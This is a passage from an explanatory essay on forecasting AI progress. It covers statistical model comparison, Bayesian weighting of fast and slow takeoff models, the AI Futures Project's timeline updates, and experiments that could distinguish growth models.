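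The score is even weaker evidence about method, because the predictions didn't all come from the methods the two men recommended. Hanson's support for Cyc came from the experience of its creator, Douglas Lenat, not from growth economics. His prediction that AI designs would converge is a better test, because he based it on the observation that new technologies usually appear in many forms before people settle on a few. AI developers later did much the same with neural networks. Yudkowsky's low estimate of the importance of computing power is also a fair test, since it came from his own analysis of how minds work. It is evidence against trusting such analyses too far.

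Most importantly, people did nearly all the AI research in the years that the scorer examined. Yudkowsky was willing to extend trends through such a period, and expected them to fail only once machines took over the research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as before, partly because of AI assistance. This comes closer to testing Yudkowsky's expectation, but a twofold speed-up doesn't favour either man, because Hanson's models of machine labour also predict faster growth. To distinguish their forecasts, one would have to see whether the gains stayed within one AI system or spread quickly to its competitors.

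## Can statistical tests and weighted forecasts settle the choice?

Forecasters need an answer before machines take over AI research, so they must work without the most informative evidence. Many use a statistical score to pick the model that best fits the historical record, or combine several models into one weighted forecast.

### Penalties for extra parameters

A curve with more parameters can bend closer to the data, so it may fit well without being right. Statisticians correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter. The two best-known scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

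AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same process. BIC approximates how probable the model is, assuming a large sample and models that were equally probable before seeing the data.

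The earlier power law, with an exponent of 1.1, starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 14.4 years. Suppose an analyst takes seven readings of it over the first three years, one every six months, with a typical error of 10%. By luck, all seven lie exactly on the true curve. The analyst compares two models: an exponential, which has a starting level and a growth rate, and a power law, which has both of these and an exponent.

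| | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 3 |
| Misfit (−2 ln L, compared with a perfect fit) | 0.5 | 0 |
| AIC | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| BIC | 4.4 | 5.8 |

Both scores favour the exponential by about 2 to 1, although the power law produced the data. This result is reasonable for predicting another reading in the same three years, because the fitted exponential stays within 4% of the true curve. But when the true curve becomes infinite, the exponential has reached only about 70,000.

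The scores also depend on what the analyst assumes about the errors. Most analysts treat errors as independent, but errors in growth data often persist from one reading to the next. Twelve monthly readings that share one mistake contain about as much information as a single reading. If that reading favours a model by 2 points, or 2.7 to 1, counting it twelve times raises the advantage to 24 points, or about 160,000 to 1.

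### Predicting withheld data

An analyst can also fit each model to the earlier part of a record and test how well it predicts the later part. This test needs no penalty for extra parameters, because a model that has merely fitted the noise will usually predict badly. But it assumes that the later part resembles the years the analyst wants to forecast.

In the three invented models of Moore's Law, progress depends on the date, on investment, and on the researchers' speed of thought, respectively. If an analyst fits them to the record up to any date, all three predict the rest perfectly, because spending keeps rising and the researchers remain human. Von Foerster's population formula predicted well for more than thirty years after publication, but then failed.

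The test is more useful if the analyst divides the record where a cause changed. For example, the analyst could fit a model to AI progress before 2024 and compare its predictions with what happened after companies expanded reinforcement learning. If the predictions fail, the analyst learns that something important changed, but still has to find out whether the cause was the new training method, higher spending or AI assistance with research.

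### Averaging a fast model and a slow one

Bayesian weighting keeps all the models and adjusts how much each one counts. The forecaster gives each model a starting weight, called a prior probability, and multiplies it by the probability the model assigned to what happened. The forecaster then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Observationally equivalent models assigned the same probability to everything in the record, so the record never changes their relative weights.

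Suppose a fast model predicts the full automation of AI research in 2 years, a slow model predicts it in 20, and a forecaster gives them equal weight. The mean is 11 years, which neither model predicts. Someone who prepares for that date will be 9 years late if the fast model is right and 9 years early if the slow one is, so the forecaster should report both dates with their weights.

Suppose the fast model allows for some delay, while the slow model gives almost no chance of automation in the first four years. If automation doesn't arrive, the weights should move towards the slow model.

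| Years without full automation | Chance of waiting this long in the fast model | Chance in the slow model | Weight on the fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | Almost 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 10% | Almost 100% | 9% |
| 4 | 1% | Almost 100% | 1% |

Other evidence can change the weights sooner. If the fast model gives an 80% chance that AI doubles the pace of research this year, and the slow model gives 20%, a doubling raises the fast model's weight from 50% to 80%. The mean forecast falls from 11 years to 5.6, which still matches neither model's prediction.

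A published median can also mislead, because a large change in it may reflect only a small change of opinion. Suppose the slow model gives a 2% chance of automation within 12 years. If the fast model's weight falls from 51% to 49%, the combined median moves from just under 4 years to about 12.

Forecasters who see the same evidence can disagree because they started with different priors. After seeing the pace of research double, someone who started at 50% on the fast model would move to 80%, someone who started at 10% would move to 31%, and someone who started at 1% would move to 4%. Priors on a model's parameters matter too. If the data point to a growth exponent close to 1.1, a power law that allowed any exponent from 1 to 3 gets about a tenth of the support of one that allowed only 1 to 1.2, because its predictions were spread over a wider range.

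The result also depends on which models the forecaster includes. If someone adds two more versions of the slow model and gives all four models equal weight, the fast model drops from 50% to 25% before there is any new evidence. The weights show only how well the models have done relative to each other. With just the original two models, the slow model has 99% of the weight after four years without automation, even if both models are wrong and automation will arrive in year 8.

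### How published forecasts combine models

In a 2021 report on explosive growth, Tom Davidson considered three views of the future economy: that growth will stay steady, that it will accelerate again, and that nobody understands long-run growth well enough to predict it. He judged it plausible that world output would grow more than 30% a year at some point this century.

His later Full Takeoff Model simulates several processes together. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI systems need to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Automation then speeds up research, which produces more effective compute.

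The AI Futures Project's own model, from December 2025, works in a similar way but starts from METR's time horizons. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The project runs many simulations with different parameter values, some supported by data and the rest guessed by the forecasters.

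Using median parameter values from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, this model moved the predicted arrival of a slightly more capable system, the "superhuman coder", to December 2031, from January 2027 in the model behind *AI 2027*.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
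| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments use up computing power | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay came from the discovery that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changes in the equations and in projected inputs. For example, in the older model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The new model includes diminishing returns, so the increase in growth fades.

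The growth law for time horizons matters just as much. With the parameter values of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, the forecast date for an automated coder is about 2029 if the time horizon grows superexponentially and 2034 if it grows exponentially. If the growth is exponential but the time horizon doubles every four months, as it had recently, the date is 2030. Kokotajlo also doubted that the other parameters should stay the same when the growth law changes.

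The new model's forecast for the period after automation includes both explosive and fading growth. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if AI systems improve only at choosing and interpreting experiments. Ten doublings would then take 26 times as long as the first, compared with 3.2 times in the *AI 2027* model. But successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the new simulations, which a single median path would not show.

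### Three ways to estimate the same date

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Each forecaster chose weights for the three methods, and the project combined the results.

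The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how changing one estimate at a time affects the date.

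| Estimate changed | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The greatest uncertainty in this table is about the present, so better measurements could reduce it without showing which growth law is right. The growth law also matters less here because the forecast covers only about four doublings. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons, by contrast, don't know what horizon to extrapolate to. Kokotajlo asked whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. Those are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling.

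All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be, because the methods share projections of computing power and a model of AI research, and one person chose the parameters for all of them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results before choosing.

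The forecasters also adjusted their final forecasts for possible mistakes in the model. For Brendan Halstead, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors that nobody had identified. An adjustment like this leaves some probability for models missing from the list, but its size is a matter of judgement.

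The published dates have moved quickly. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, the AI Futures Project (2026) subtitled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". METR's report on Anthropic had just appeared, and thezvi argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters were reacting to evidence they should have accounted for months earlier.

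### Maps of assumptions

Some researchers map the claims behind a forecast instead of averaging finished models. They might ask whether intelligence rose faster during hominin evolution, whether the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and whether larger neural networks keep gaining new abilities. They then estimate how likely each claim would be if intelligence were easy to improve beyond the human level, and how likely if it were hard. This separates how confident they are in a claim from how relevant it is to AI.

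For example, suppose each of the three claims is true and would be twice as likely if further improvement were easy than if it were hard. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the claims as independent, multiplies these ratios to get 8 to 1 in favour of easy improvement. But the claims about evolution and the brain both concern the same increase in hominin brain size. If they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio falls to 4 to 1. A map can show this choice, but the forecaster still has to decide how much the claims overlap.

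### What graded forecasts can show

The AI Futures Project has also checked its past predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measures it could grade had reached about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of this increase may have occurred because they had removed some old predictions and regraded others.

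The grade depends on how the graders combine the results. The 65% figure gives equal weight to categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. For 80% time horizons, the pace was 104% of the prediction when compared with a central path from the project's 2025 model, and 66% when compared with a path that the project had originally published with an error.

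Grading a scenario this way assumes that it has the right shape and events are only happening faster or slower. Suppose a scenario's first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, but every doubling actually takes eight months. Progress would be at 75% of the predicted pace after eight months, 68% after two years and 59% after four. The steady fall would show that the scenario has the wrong shape, but the first grade alone looks like a modest delay. Graders can detect such a fall only if they use the same measures each time, which the project didn't do between February and August.

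Forecasters can also use the right equations with the wrong numbers. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted the writer Scott Alexander's retrospective on forecasts by Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra's 2020 report had estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain. Both forecasters predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. A tenfold improvement takes almost nine years at the lower rate and about two at the higher one.

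When the AI Futures Project updated Davidson's Full Takeoff Model for faster progress in computing power and algorithms, the model's forecast moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The original date was probably too late, but that is only weak evidence against the model's equations.

Survey forecasts about AI have been both too high and too low. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected the best score on the SWE-bench Verified programming test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress. Experts could underestimate progress because they assume a steady rate that is too slow or because they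 miss an acceleration. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the same forecasts for several years and checking whether the shortfall grows faster than it would from a constant error in the rate.

Even perfect benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle the date of human-level AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone who predicts the same scores can expect a much later date because they think benchmarks reveal less about the remaining work. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

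### Finding observations on which the models disagree

A forecaster can design a better test by writing down what each model predicts for a measurable quantity, then comparing the gap between the predictions with the likely measurement error.

A sudden change in staffing can distinguish the two versions of Jones's model that produce 20% annual growth. If a company doubles its research staff overnight, progress should immediately speed up by 74% when λ is 0.8 but by only 32% when λ is 0.4. Steady growth gives the ratio λ/β, so measuring λ would also give β. Ordinary hiring is poor evidence because companies hire more when they expect progress. A merger, or a loss of staff for reasons unrelated to expected progress, would make a better natural experiment.

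Changes in computing power can show how well extra thinking replaces experiments. The table gives research effort as a share of its normal level when computing power falls and the staff stays the same, assuming that the two inputs are equally important at first. A higher elasticity of substitution, σ, means that labour replaces computing power more easily.

| Computing power | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
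|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal amount | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| A tenth of the normal amount | 18% | 32% | 43% |

If a delayed data centre halves a company's computing power, the three predictions differ by only a few percentage points. A cut to a tenth separates them clearly. No company would accept that cut for all its research, but a company could impose it on a few randomly chosen teams, as a stronger version of the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggested. If computing power is only halved, the gap between the predictions for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 is a quarter as wide, so the experiment needs about 16 times as many teams, assuming teams' results vary by the same number of percentage points in both cases. The experiment should also last long enough for researchers to find methods that use less computing power, or it will make labour seem harder to substitute for computing power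 than it is.

A company could also use AI agents that do research to test the effect of thinking speed, which no record of human research could isolate. It could run two groups of identical agents with the same total computation, but give one group half as many agents running twice as fast. The calendar model predicts no difference in progress. If research depends mainly on steps that must be finished in order, the faster group should make more progress, though waiting for experiments would reduce its advantage.

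Companies could measure generation time alongside growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* relates it to doubling time by

doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement per round)

where the improvement is the factor by which capability grows. If each round takes six months and doubles capability, the doubling time is six months. It falls to three months if rounds shorten to three months, or if they still take six months but quadruple capability. Only shrinking generation times can lead to a singularity, so forecasters need both measurements. Lifland and colleagues found that their model's very fast takeoffs became less likely once they included the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms.

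Repeated measurements of the research speed-up would help distinguish a constant boost from a growing one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that AI could make progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, so that each year brings a decade of ordinary progress. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is consistent with both a constant boost and the start of an acceleration. If AI assistance caused this speed-up and the feedback is strong, the speed-up should keep increasing as the models improve, even when staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

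Forecasters can commit to an interpretation before the results arrive. In December 2025, Kokotajlo described two explanations for the recent growth in time horizons. If companies had simply expanded reinforcement learning, growth should soon slow towards its long-run average, a doubling about every 196 days. If superexponential growth had begun, the doubling time should keep shrinking from the recent 89 days. The rough estimate of 121 days for February to September 2026 fits neither prediction well.

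Kokotajlo feared that METR would have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027 because building and timing longer tasks costs so much. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or heading towards infinity. He thought regular, high-quality studies of how much AI helps programmers would be a better guide, but nobody can go back and run them for earlier years.
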